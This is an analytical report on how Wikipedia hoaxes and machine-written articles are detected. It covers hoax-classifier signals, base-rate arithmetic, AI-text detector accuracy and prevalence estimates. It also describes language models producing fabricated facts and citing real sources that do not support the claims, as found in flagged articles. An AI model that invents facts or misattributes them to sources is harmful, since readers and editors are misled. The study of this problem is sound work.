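Some of these differences also depend on the sample. Elebiary and Ciampaglia compared hoaxes from Wikipedia's public list with all the genuine articles created on the same days. Most of the hoaxes were about as long as the genuine articles or slightly shorter, and their links to other articles were about as dense. But the hoaxes again had less formatting and fewer links to outside websites. Elebiary and Ciampaglia point out that creating outside pages to link to would take a hoaxer a lot of work.

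### How the linked pages are connected

Kumar and colleagues also looked at whether the articles a page links to are linked to each other. They measured this with the clustering coefficient, the share of possible pairs of those articles that are connected by a link.

Suppose a genuine article on a dock strike links to articles on the port, the dock company, the union and the union's leader. Four articles make six pairs. If five of those pairs are linked in either direction, the coefficient is five sixths, or about 0.83. The invented entry on the Wendle Lock strike might link to Lincolnshire, Sunday, trade unions and canal locks. If only one of those six pairs is linked, the coefficient is about 0.17. The strike article doesn't count, since it links to all four and would make any set of pages look connected.

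Genuine articles tended to have higher coefficients than lasting hoaxes. The researchers conclude that it is easy for a hoaxer to make an article look realistic but hard to fit an invented subject into the network of real ones. One likely reason is that a real strike involved a particular company in a particular town, whose articles already refer to each other. An invented strike has no such related articles, so its author may have to link to general subjects that would suit many articles.

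The measure is unreliable for articles with few links, because one connection more or less changes the result a great deal, so the researchers left out articles with ten links or fewer. They also compared only articles with similar numbers of links, because long lists of links tend to be less tightly connected. The median lasting hoax had 11 links, so the comparison leaves out a large share of these hoaxes. Reeves and Simperl write that other software relying on Wikipedia's link structure also has trouble placing articles with few links.

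### Mentions that appear just before the article

People often write a Wikipedia article because other articles already mention its subject. An invented subject shouldn't have earlier mentions, so Kumar and colleagues searched 11 terabytes of old page versions for each article's title. They found at least one earlier mention for about 60% of genuine articles, 40% of lasting hoaxes and 20% of failed hoaxes.

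Some of these mentions were accidental. The search looked only for matching characters, so it would count the song title "The Times They Are a-Changin'" in Bob Dylan's article as a mention of the newspaper *The Times*. Failed hoaxes often had ordinary names such as "Texas style", which could appear in unrelated articles.

Some earlier mentions of hoax subjects were probably planted. Among lasting hoaxes with an earlier mention, 24% were first mentioned less than an hour before the article appeared, and 35% more than a year before. For genuine articles with an earlier mention, the figures were under 5% and 75%.

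Only 40% of lasting hoaxes had any earlier mention, so the timing figures, including the 24%, must refer to that group and not to all lasting hoaxes. About one lasting hoax in ten (24% of 40%), or roughly 29 of the 301, therefore had a first mention less than an hour old.

In a planted mention, somebody adds the invented name to an existing article, such as a list of strikes, shortly before the hoax is published. A patroller who searches Wikipedia for the name then finds what looks like independent support. The existing article's edit history records which account or internet address added the name, and when.

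Hoaxers rarely seem to have planted the first mention from the account that created the article. The article's creator had made the first mention for 21% of hoaxes and 19% of genuine articles. But users who were not logged in had made 45% of the first mentions of hoaxes, compared with 19% for genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers themselves. They also suspect that hoaxers planted some mentions from second accounts, but they could not check this.

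### The account behind the article

Creators of genuine articles were mostly established editors. Three quarters had been registered for over a year, and the median creator had made at least 500 edits. The median is probably higher than 500, because the researchers collected at most 500 edits per person.

The last row of the table shows that hoaxers often published within an hour of registering. But the share published that quickly is 25% for both lasting hoaxes and wrongly flagged articles. A very new account therefore helps distinguish a hoax from the average genuine article, but is little help in telling whether a newcomer's article is a hoax.

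Wikipedia's 2018 rule against direct publishing by newcomers has made these figures out of date. According to Kudpung (2018), an administrator writing in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, editors voted for the rule by 207 to 26, and new users must now wait four days and make ten edits before creating an article directly. An hour-old account can therefore no longer publish a hoax directly.

The creator's history may still be useful in other forms. In the debate that Kudpung reports, an administrator called MER-C argued that the rule had made paid advertising detectable from simple patterns of behaviour. This was one person's experience with advertising, and nobody in the debate tested the idea on hoaxes.

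### What the classifiers achieved

Kumar and colleagues combined ten measurements from the four groups of features in a random forest. This program builds many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the account more than a day old?", and goes with the majority result. They trained a separate version for each classification task. In every test, each class made up half of the articles, so guessing would have scored 50%.

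| Question | Articles compared | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this article a hoax? | 301 lasting hoaxes and 301 genuine articles | 92% | 98% |
| Is this flagged article really a hoax? | 960 wrongly flagged articles and 960 hoaxes | 76% | 86% |
| Will this hoax pass patrol? | 2,692 hoaxes that passed and as many that did not | 66% | 71% |

The first question was the easiest, probably because genuine articles, unlike hoaxes, typically come from experienced editors. The second compares hoaxes with articles that had already raised suspicion. Newcomers wrote many of those articles, so the same signals are less helpful.

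Predicting which hoaxes would pass patrol was even harder. The outcome also depends on how carefully one patroller looked that day, which none of the ten measurements captures. A fourth classifier predicted whether a hoax that had passed patrol would survive beyond a given time. Its AUC was about 75% when that time was a day or more.

The creator's history was the most informative group of signals for the first two questions, although link clustering alone did equally well on the first. Appearance and the creator's history were the most useful for predicting whether a hoax would pass patrol. The usefulness of appearance fits with the high share of plain text in hoaxes that failed patrol, since patrollers see the formatting first.

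Kumar and colleagues conclude in their paper that superficial features alone can identify hoaxes "quite accurately" when the articles are not matched. On their project's web page, they state that a classifier using only appearance does no better than chance, but that result applies to the matched pairs from the experiment with human raters.

The matched pairs are also the closest thing to a test of how well the classifier detects hoaxes that look as good as genuine articles. The full classifier identified the hoax in 86% of these pairs. That figure is comparable to its AUC of 98% in the ordinary test, since both measure how often it rates a hoax as more likely to be fake than a genuine article. By that comparison, errors rose from 2% to 14% of pairs once appearance was no longer a clue.

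Matching may have weakened other signals too. Genuine articles that look like hoaxes may come from less experienced editors, whose account histories also look more like a hoaxer's. The pairs used only 64 hoaxes. These are apparently the same 64 that SNAP later published because copies survived on other websites, and they may not be typical.

Kumar and colleagues then ran the hoax classifier on Wikipedia's entire revision history. It flagged an article on Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, which had survived for 6 years and 11 months. It also flagged one on Maurice Foxell, supposedly a children's author with a knighthood, after 1 year and 7 months. Editors confirmed that the Moertel article was a hoax and deleted both. These finds show that the classifier can discover old hoaxes, but the paper doesn't give the number of genuine articles it also flagged, so it is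 unclear how much checking each discovery took.

### When hoaxes are rare, most flags are wrong

Far fewer than half of Wikipedia's articles are hoaxes. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate is one in 1,000, since nobody knows the real one. Suppose also that the classifier catches 92% of hoaxes and correctly clears 92% of genuine articles, which is one way to get 92% accuracy in a balanced test.

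Among 100,000 articles, 100 would be hoaxes and 99,900 would be genuine. The classifier would flag 92 of the hoaxes and 7,992 of the genuine articles, so only about 1% of its 8,084 flags would be correct.

| Share of articles that are hoaxes | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 92% |
| 1 in 10 | 56% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |

Patrol makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer hoaxes among the articles a classifier checks afterward. In the 2016 data, patrollers let through about one hoax in six. If six in 1,000 new articles were hoaxes, about one in 1,000 would remain after patrol.

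A classifier whose flags are right 1% of the time could still save patrollers some work, because checking only flagged articles would turn up hoaxes about 11 times as often as checking articles at random. But with 8,000 flags to check, few volunteers would continue for long.

An operator could also make the classifier stricter, so it flags only the most suspicious articles. If its scores for hoaxes and genuine articles follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUC of 98% would catch about 43% of hoaxes while wrongly flagging only one genuine article in 1,000. Among the same 100,000 articles, it would correctly flag 43 hoaxes and wrongly flag about 100 genuine articles, so 30% of its flags would be correct.

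That estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curves at their extremes. The assumption predicts an accuracy of about 93% in a balanced test, close to the reported 92%. But 301 genuine articles are too few to show whether the classifier would make only one false alarm per 1,000.

Human flags were much more reliable than the classifier. In the study's data, editors deleted 21,218 flagged articles as hoaxes, while 960 survived after editors removed the warning. About 96% of the flags were therefore right in the judgement of other Wikipedia editors, who may occasionally have deleted a genuine article. Unlike the classifier, an editor can search the web for the subject before adding a warning, and many of the hoaxes were crude.

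Because the classifier relies heavily on the creator's history, its false alarms would fall mostly on newcomers. Kumar and colleagues warn that deleting a genuine article as a hoax could discourage its author from contributing again.

### How much can software learn from the words alone?

Account histories and old page versions are specific to Wikipedia, so a method that needs only the text would be useful on other sites. *HOAXPEDIA* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) tested this idea on 311 known hoaxes taken from earlier research, Wikipedia's lists and the Internet Archive. It compared them with about 30,000 genuine articles whose titles were similar in meaning, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by learning that hoaxes tend to be about, say, minor historical figures.

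Simple measures of style hardly differed. The median sentence had 22.0 words in hoaxes and 21.2 in genuine articles, and both scored at a US ninth-grade level on a standard readability formula. The hoaxes were shorter, with a median of 1,057 words against 1,777. The 2016 study found the reverse, so the difference in length seems to depend mostly on how researchers choose the articles.

Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke then trained language models to distinguish hoaxes from genuine articles, with 2, 10 or 100 genuine articles for every hoax. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of hoaxes caught with the share of flagged articles that are hoaxes. A perfect score is 1, and the score is high only if both shares are high.

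| Model and text | 2 genuine per hoax | 10 genuine per hoax | 100 genuine per hoax |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, full article | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa-base, full article | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| BERT-large, full article | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Albert-base, full article | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa-large, first sentence only | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa-large, all but the first sentence | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

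The best model's performance dropped only slightly as hoaxes became rarer, while that of the weaker models dropped sharply. The best model's result is impressive for a program that cannot look anything up, and it suggests that the wording of hoaxes differs from that of real entries in ways the simple style measures do not capture.

The last row raises doubts about how stable the result is. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke write that removing the first sentence lowers the score by about 2%, but this holds only with two genuine articles per hoax. With 100 genuine articles per hoax, the score falls from 0.79 to 0.58. A single sentence is unlikely to matter that much in a thousand-word article, and the test set contained only about a hundred hoaxes, so chance probably explains part of the drop.

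Without the first sentence, the model caught 51% of the hoaxes at the 1:100 ratio, and 67% of its flags were right, which means it wrongly flagged about 0.3% of genuine articles. With one hoax per 1,000 articles, about 15% of its flags would be right.

Even 15% may be too optimistic, because many of the hoaxes were old copies from archives, while the genuine articles were on Wikipedia, where editors may have been improving them for years. A model could partly be learning to recognise old or neglected pages. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke want to look for accidental clues of this kind in future work.

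Four much larger models did worse. When the researchers simply asked them whether an article was a hoax, the best, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored at most 0.59. After training at the 1:100 ratio, all four scored about 0.5. According to an earlier version of the paper, they called every article genuine, which gives a nearly perfect score on genuine articles, zero on hoaxes and an average of about 0.5. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

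The paper also reports that articles' edit histories were a better guide than their text, with F1 scores of 0.88, 0.83 and 0.80 at the three ratios. But the hoaxes were edited mostly at the beginning and end of their lives, and the researchers attribute the late edits to the discovery and deletion discussion. The classifier was therefore partly detecting that editors had already found the hoax, so these scores don't show that edit histories would help anyone find an undiscovered one.

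### What people were reading before the hoax appeared

Elebiary and Ciampaglia examined whether hoaxes tend to appear when many people are already reading about related subjects. They had suitable traffic records for 83 hoaxes and treated the articles that each hoax linked to as its topic.

For each hoax, researchers measured the typical traffic to the linked articles in the week before its creation and the week after. They subtracted the second figure from the first and divided the difference by the sum of the two. If the linked articles had 300 views before and 200 after, the result would be 100 ÷ 500, or 0.2. A positive result means that the linked articles had more traffic before the hoax was created than after. The researchers then compared each hoax's result with the average for all genuine articles created on the same day.

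Attention came earlier for 75 of the 83 hoaxes (90%), and the average difference was 0.123. Hoaxers may choose subjects that are already popular, or the same events may interest both readers and hoaxers.

The direction of the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is much less certain than the paper suggests. The paper's 95% confidence interval, 0.1227 to 0.1234, is far too narrow for a sample of 83 hoaxes, eight of which had differences of zero or less. With that much variation, the interval would have to be at least 20 times as wide.

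The 90% could also overstate how much hoaxes differ from genuine articles, because each hoax was compared with an average. New articles on breaking news, for example, may be followed by large surges in traffic to related pages. A few such surges would lower the day's average, leaving most ordinary genuine articles above it too. The paper doesn't report how many genuine articles were above their own day's average.

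Patrollers could not use this measure on a new article, because it requires traffic figures for the following week. It is more useful for explaining when people write hoaxes than for finding them.

### Would these signals work on machine-written entries?

Nobody seems to have run the 2016 classifier on model-written hoaxes. The closest evidence comes from *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, which compared all new articles from August 2024 with 207 English articles that AI-text detectors had flagged.

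The flagged articles had fewer footnotes (0.67 per sentence against 0.97) and far fewer links (0.38 per word against 1.77). These link figures are too high for running text alone, so they probably include navigation tables. Flagged articles in the French, German and Italian editions also had fewer links, but the Italian ones had slightly more footnotes.

In 2024, machine-written articles still resembled hoaxes in one respect, their shortage of links. That may have changed, since models can easily add links and the shortage may have arisen because people pasted in a chatbot's plain text. The figures also cover machine-written articles in general, not fabrications specifically.

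The contents of the table below are inferred from how each signal works, not from tests. The table distinguishes hoaxes that new accounts create with a model from unintended fabrications that established editors add to entries on real subjects.

| Signal | Model-written hoax from a new account | Good-faith model text from an established editor |
|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | Probably no longer useful | Not useful |
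| Connections among linked pages | Uncertain | Normal, because the subject is real |
| Earlier mentions of the subject | Still useful | Normal, because the subject is real |
| Creator's history | Still useful | Misleading, because the editor looks trustworthy |
| Predictability of the wording | Probably reversed | Probably reversed |

Link clustering is an uncertain signal for machine-written hoaxes. Because a language model has learned from its training text which subjects belong together, it might choose a more tightly connected set of links than a human hoaxer would. Or it might link to general subjects when there is nothing specific to link to. Researchers could settle this by measuring the clustering coefficient for known machine-written hoaxes.

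In another experiment, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke measured how well language models could predict the next words in each article, and hoaxes were harder to predict. The difference may have had little to do with truth, because developers train models on Wikipedia and the models had probably seen many of the genuine articles before. Language models also tend to choose likely wording, so a hoax written by one would probably be easier to predict and look more genuine on this measure.

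Earlier mentions of the subject and the creator's editing history seem to be the signals most likely to keep working for whole hoax articles, because both depend on things outside the article. A model can write about an invented fortress in seconds, but that doesn't put the fortress's name into articles from five years ago or give a new account years of useful edits.

But these signals have failed before. Zhemao had been editing Chinese Wikipedia for a decade when a reader exposed her, and her invented articles referred to each other, so her editing experience and those links would both have made the articles look genuine. The 2016 study also drew its signals only from hoaxes that editors eventually caught. Hoaxes that were never caught may look more like real entries on the same signals.

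Unintended fabrications are a different problem. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* examined who had created 45 articles that both of its detectors flagged. Some were newcomers advertising a business, often in their first article, a pattern that a creator's history could reveal. Others had written dozens of articles on subjects such as fungi or snakes, apparently knew their field and seemed to be using a model as a writing tool.

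An editor of that second kind might ask a model for a paragraph on a little-known fungus and publish it without checking. The fungus exists and has appeared in a list of species for years. The links lead to closely related articles, and the editor has thousands of good edits. A classifier like the one from 2016 would correctly call the article genuine, because it is not a hoax. But if the model has invented the year in which somebody first described the fungus, none of these signals would reveal the error, and an editor would have to check the source.

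Judging by the reasons they give, editors who tag suspected AI text are relying less on the text itself. Morgenstern and colleagues found that the share of reasons citing a feature of the text fell from about 80% in December 2025 to under 20% in September 2026, while the share citing something outside the article rose to more than 80%.

At first, the reasons given in the tags mostly pointed to the advice page on signs of AI writing. From July, most pointed to a noticeboard where volunteers coordinate the cleanup. A link to the noticeboard usually means that somebody already suspected the page, so it adds no new evidence. The researchers did not check whether the tags were right, so the change doesn't show that evidence from outside the article works better.

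## How much encyclopedia text is machine-written, and how well can detectors tell?

Nearly every estimate of how much Wikipedia text comes from language models relies on AI-text detectors. If a detector misses half of the machine-written articles, an estimate that simply counts the flagged articles will be about half the true figure.

### How detectors work

Some detectors are classifiers trained on many examples of human and machine-written text to tell the two apart. Pangram and GPTZero are commercial examples. GPTZero's makers keep its workings private. Pangram has an open version, a small language model called Llama-3.2-3B with further training for this task. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used this version in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*.

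*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that Pangram splits a long text into segments, estimates the probability that a model wrote each one, and combines the results into a single label. Pangram labels a text "AI" if more than 80% of it appears machine-generated, according to Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*. An article probably wouldn't get that label if only one of its ten paragraphs is machine-written, even if that paragraph is fabricated.

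A classifier learns the writing patterns of the models in its training examples. It may miss text from a new model with different patterns until its developers retrain it.

Binoculars, a free detector, doesn't need to be trained on examples of machine-written text. It measures how predictable a text is to a language model, because models tend to choose likely words. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. If a model gives each actual next word a probability of about one in eight, the text's perplexity is about 8.

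Perplexity alone would be misleading, because a passage full of Ottoman names is hard to predict whoever wrote it. Binoculars therefore uses two related models and also calculates their cross-perplexity, which is how surprising one model's predictions are to the other on the same passage. Its score is

log(perplexity) ÷ log(cross-perplexity)

and a low score suggests a machine. Suppose a passage about a fortress has a top figure of 3.0 and a bottom figure of 3.9, which gives 0.77. A passage about the weather has 2.4 and 2.5, which gives 0.96. The fortress passage is harder to predict, but it is much easier than the two models would lead one to expect, so Binoculars considers it more likely to be machine-written.

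Binoculars can mistake a genuine old Wikipedia article for machine-written text. Its models were trained on Wikipedia articles, and text that a model has seen before is easy for it to predict.

### Estimates for Wikipedia and the wider web

| Pages | Detector | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New English Wikipedia articles | GPTZero | August 2024 | 5.4% flagged |
| New English Wikipedia articles | Binoculars | August 2024 | 3.3% flagged |
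| New articles and drafts | Pangram | Late 2025 | About 20% flagged |
| New articles and drafts | Pangram | Early 2026 | 15–16% flagged |
| Web pages of any age | Open Pangram and Binoculars | August 2026 | About 24%, corrected for errors |

The 2024 figures come from *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. GPTZero flagged 5.36% of articles, with a limit of 1% false positives set on articles from before March 2022. The paper subtracts that 1% to get 4.36%, which it calls a lower bound because there was no way to count the machine-written articles that both detectors missed.

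Both detectors slightly exceeded the 1% limit. One flagged 39 of the 2,965 old articles (1.3%), and the other flagged 31. Subtracting 1.3% instead would lower the estimate only to about 4%.

The overlap between the two detectors is better evidence that they found something real. Both detectors flagged 45 of the same new articles, compared with about five expected if they had flagged at random, and none of the same old articles.

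In a review in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, *"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles*, Bayer (2024) still doubts that the 1% limit carries over to new articles, because the old articles had been through years of editing. The researchers also extracted the old and new texts with different software, and small formatting differences can affect a detector.

The paper responds to the first objection by pointing out that old articles with more edits tended to have slightly higher AI scores, so the true false-positive rate for new articles may be below 1%. Bayer thinks many people would take the same finding as a reason to trust the detectors less, since human edits shouldn't make a text look more machine-written.

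A single editor can also change the result. One prolific contributor to Italian Wikipedia created 57 articles that Binoculars flagged and GPTZero did not. The editor explained in a note that they were translations from French Wikipedia. Without these articles, Binoculars would not have flagged more Italian articles than GPTZero did.

The higher figures for 2025 and 2026 come from WikiProject AI Cleanup. Its co-founder, Ellia Lebleu, worked with Pangram and described the results in an IEEE Spectrum interview in October 2026. The numbers in the table are from a summary of that interview, Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026). AI agents wrote the summary, and the site published it without a human reading it first, so it may contain errors.

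The late 2025 count used a different detector from the 2024 count and included drafts, so machine-written articles did not necessarily become four times as common between the two. The share among published articles may be well below 20%, because reviewers reject many drafts.

Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from the wider web, collected between 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text by the end of that period. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

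This figure covers all pages online at the time, while the Wikipedia figures cover only new pages. Most Wikipedia articles are older than ChatGPT, so the share for Wikipedia as a whole must be far lower than the share among its new articles. The web study also found less machine-written text on the best-connected sites (11.6%), which include Wikimedia's, than on the least connected (27.5%).

Some errors probably remain after the correction. The study's estimates for 2019 range from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how well connected the site was, even though very few people were publishing text from language models then.

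### From flagged articles to machine-written articles

False alarms raise the share of articles that a detector flags as machine-written, and misses lower it. Estimating the true share requires the detector's false-positive rate and its sensitivity, which is the share of machine-written articles it catches.

Suppose a detector flags 50 of 1,000 articles, or 5%. Its false-positive rate is 1% and its sensitivity is 80%. If *x* of the articles are machine-written, the detector should flag 80% of those and 1% of the rest:

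0.80*x* + 0.01(1,000 − *x*) = 50

This gives *x* = 40 ÷ 0.79, or about 51 articles. The true share is therefore about 5%, almost the same as the flagged share, because the detector's 10 misses and 9 or 10 false alarms nearly cancel out. In general,

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate method that lets the error rates vary with a page's language, length and type of site.

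The table keeps the 5% flagged share and the 1% false-positive rate but changes the sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Estimated true share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0% |
| 80% | 5.1% |
| 60% | 6.8% |
| 40% | 10.3% |
| 20% | 21.1% |

The false-positive rate also matters, especially when few articles are machine-written. If a detector catches 80% of machine-written articles, a false-positive rate of 2% would lower the estimated share of such articles to 3.8%. If the false-positive rate were 5%, every flagged article could be a false positive.

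The overlap between the two detectors in the 2024 study gives a rough estimate of GPTZero's sensitivity. After allowing for a 1% false-positive rate, GPTZero had about 127 correct flags and Binoculars about 67. If all 45 shared flags were correct, GPTZero caught 45 of the 67 machine-written articles that Binoculars found, or 67%. Dividing 127 by 0.67 gives about 190 machine-written articles, or 6.5% of the total.

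Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching two samples of animals and counting how many appear in both. The method assumes that the two samples are independent, but detectors probably tend to catch the same obvious cases, so the 6.5% estimate may be too low.

The apparent fall from 20% to 15–16% in early 2026 could also reflect a drop in Pangram's sensitivity. Suppose the true share stayed at 25% and Pangram had no false alarms. It would flag 20% of pages if it caught 80% of the machine-written ones, and 15.5% if newer models lowered its detection rate to 62%. Le Fil IA mentions both this possibility and the effect of Wikipedia's new rules, and nobody knows which was responsible.

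Rules and warnings can make a difference. Based on the earlier trend, Wiki Education expected about 25% of its participants to add machine-written text to live articles in the second half of 2025. After it started automatically emailing people whose text the detector Pangram had flagged, only 5% were flagged for doing so. Some participants may have learned to disguise machine-written text rather than stop using it, and a detector can't show how many.

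### Tests on encyclopedia text

Pangram seems to raise very few false alarms on ordinary Wikipedia prose. When Wiki Education ran it on 3,078 new articles from its courses, it flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A team that includes a Wiki Education employee also tested student edits going back to 2015. Without access to the edits' dates, Pangram classified all of those from before ChatGPT as human.

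Zero false positives in a small sample doesn't prove the false-positive rate is zero. If 500 of the tested articles were old enough, for example, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.6% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. A company spokesperson gave Semafor a rate of 0.01%, which would take tens of thousands of human-written texts to confirm.

Pangram had more trouble with text that isn't ordinary prose. Wiki Education had 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025, only 314 of them about live articles. Most of the others came from practice pages, where Pangram sometimes wrongly flagged bibliographies and outlines. These mix sentences with citations, headings, bullet points and fragments, much as a finished encyclopedia entry does.

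The organisation responded by sending Pangram only the prose from each edit, as plain text. This probably prevents many false alarms, but it also means the detector is unlikely to examine the formatted reference list, where a fabricated reference would be.

Misses are much harder to count, because nobody knows which recent articles are machine-written. In a 2026 update on its work, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, Wiki Education writes that it has "no good way of assessing [Pangram's] false negatives". It was otherwise pleased with Pangram, whose makers gave it free access.

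Researchers can avoid this problem by producing the machine-written text themselves. For *WETBench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025) collected Wikipedia text from before ChatGPT and had language models write their own versions. The models did tasks that editors might give them, such as writing a section's opening paragraph from search results, summarising an article or making a biased sentence neutral. The collection has 101,940 texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese.

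Detectors trained for these tasks averaged 78% accuracy. Methods that need no training examples, including Binoculars, averaged 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

*TSM-Bench* (2026), by Quaremba, Black and colleagues, extended the test and compared these editing jobs with the simple request "Write a Wikipedia article about" a given title. Four ready-made detectors were all over 93% accurate on articles from the simple request, but between 47% and 73% accurate on the editing jobs.

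The next table shows English results for Binoculars and for mDeBERTa, a classifier that the researchers trained separately for each job.

| What the model wrote | Binoculars | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Opening paragraph of a section | 58% | 89% |
| Second part of a human-written paragraph | 52% | 86% |
| Summary of an article | 60% | 90% |
| Neutral version of a biased paragraph | 57% | 81% |
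| Neutral version of a biased sentence | 52% | 63% |

For fabricated entries, the difference between the simple request and the editing jobs matters more than any single score. Detectors work well on the simple request, which is close to what a prankster does when asking a chatbot for a whole article on an imaginary fortress. They work badly on the editing jobs, such as writing a paragraph from search results, where an editor may publish an error without meaning to. Unintended fabrications may therefore be harder to detect than lazy hoaxes.

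Classifiers trained on one task usually did much worse on the others. One trained on articles generated from the simple request relied heavily on superficial clues such as section-heading symbols. This makes Bayer's concern about text extraction more plausible, though GPTZero and Binoculars may not use the same clues.

These scores may understate how well detectors work. Quaremba and colleagues did not test Pangram or GPTZero. The neutral versions of biased sentences also kept most of the original human wording, so calling them human-written is not a serious mistake. And the texts came from older models such as GPT-4o, so the results don't show how well detectors recognise text from the models people use now.

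### Why do evaluations disagree?

The detector Pangram almost never mistook human writing for machine writing, or the reverse, on passages of medium length or longer in a 2025 University of Chicago study, Columbia Journalism Review reports. It did worse in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), missing 13.5% of machine-written texts, while GPTZero missed 38.4%. Changing the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 made little difference.

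The same evaluation included human texts that a model had polished. Pangram flagged 80.1% of these and GPTZero 48.5%. A polished text may still contain only its human author's claims, so a Wikipedia editor looking for invented facts might not want it flagged, though a university might.

Pangram also flagged 14.9% of the unaltered texts, but these dated from 2023 to 2025, so some of their authors may have used a language model. The figure is therefore not a false-positive rate, and it doesn't contradict the very low false-positive rates on older text.

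Two good detectors can disagree often. *AI use in American newspapers* compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labeled human-written and half machine-written. GPTZero's labels matched for 88.2% of them. GPTZero labeled 108 of Pangram's 500 machine-written articles as human-written, but only 10 of the other 500 as machine-written. Either GPTZero misses more machine-written text or Pangram wrongly flags more human writing. The first is more likely, given Pangram's clean record on student work from before ChatGPT.

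Authors' disclosures are another imperfect check on detectors. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) found that a detector flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors said they had used a language model. Many may have used it only to correct their English, so the other 60% may not all be misses.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly allowed or forbade AI use while 211 undergraduates wrote essays under supervision. In the group allowed to use AI, the share of text that an AI-text detector flagged was 22.2 percentage points higher. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the difference disappeared, so the detector was evidently responding to AI use rather than to a lasting difference between the groups' writing. The experiment does not show how often the detector missed AI text,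 because the researchers did not know exactly how much of each essay a model had written.

If the detectors were as sensitive on Wikipedia as in the academic evaluation, GPTZero's estimate of 5.4% for August 2024 would rise to about 7%, close to the 6.5% from the overlap method. Pangram's estimate of 20% for late 2025 would rise to about 23%, assuming almost no false alarms. These figures are rough because academic writing differs from encyclopedia writing, and the software versions may have differed too.

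Estimates for other languages are even less reliable. In a multilingual test, Binoculars detected only about 15% of the non-English machine-written texts, so Visokay and colleagues used it only on English pages. The 2024 study found lower shares of flagged articles in French, German and Italian than in English, but the detectors may have missed more machine-written articles in those languages.

### What a score leaves out

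Like a reader who recognises model-written prose, even a perfect detector would clear every human-written hoax and flag accurate text from a model.

Detectors are poorly suited to catching hoax facts. A false date or an invented quotation may be just a few words long, and even the classifier trained for the task was only 63% accurate on single sentences. If the rest of the article is human-written, a detector will probably label the whole article "human".

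A flag also doesn't show who added the machine-written text. Some of Wiki Education's students got an alert after copying a section of an existing article to their practice pages, because somebody else had already put chatbot text in the article. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) describes an instructor who uses such cases to show students why the rule against pasting in chatbot text matters.

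Even as evidence of machine writing, a flag is more reliable on some articles than on others. In the example with 1,000 articles, about 40 of the 50 flags (81%) would be right. On an article unchanged since 2015, a flag would almost certainly be a false alarm. An editor should therefore check the date of the text as well as the score.

林 reports that a high detector score alone is not a valid reason for speedy deletion on English Wikipedia. Wiki Education doesn't treat a flag from Pangram as proof either, but its staff use flags to choose which passages to compare with their cited sources, because it has found that flagged text often fails that check.

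## Do the cited sources support what machine-written entries say?

The cited sources often do not support what machine-written entries say. In the summer of 2025, Wiki Education staff checked flagged articles from the organisation's courses against their cited sources. Most of the sources were real, but many did not contain the facts attributed to them.

These courses matter to Wikipedia as a whole because Wiki Education brings in about 19% of new active editors on the English edition. In early 2025, its staff kept finding bold words and bulleted lists in odd places, both typical of chatbot text. About half of the staff later spent a month manually reviewing the 178 articles that Pangram had flagged among the 3,078 created since 2022.

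Only 7% of the flagged articles (about 12) cited invented sources, fewer than expected. More than two-thirds (at least 119) failed verification, meaning they contained sentences that the cited sources did not support. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

A sentence that fails verification may still be true. Another book may support it, or the model may have made it up, and an editor can't tell which from the cited source. The editor has to look for a better source or delete the sentence.

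Repairing the articles probably took far longer than writing them. Staff cut some to a few sentences, moved recent ones back to practice pages and proposed others for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors cancelled several of those proposals, although the staff considered the content entirely fabricated.

### Real sources on the wrong subject

The beetle *Estola albosignata*, whose entry cited real but irrelevant German and French publications, is a good case for seeing what each kind of check can find. An editor could ask four questions about each reference:

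1. **Does the publication exist?** Yes, in both cases.
2. **Do the title, author and year match a catalogue?** Probably, since the publications are real.
3. **Is it about this beetle?** No, in both cases.
4. **Does it contain the claim?** Almost certainly not, given the answer to the third question.

Software can answer the first two questions without opening either publication. The third requires a person or program to read at least a summary in German or French.

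The beetle is an easy case because its references fail at the third question. Most of the sources in Wiki Education's flagged articles were on the right subject and failed only at the fourth, which takes longer to establish because a reader may have to read the whole document to be sure a fact isn't there.

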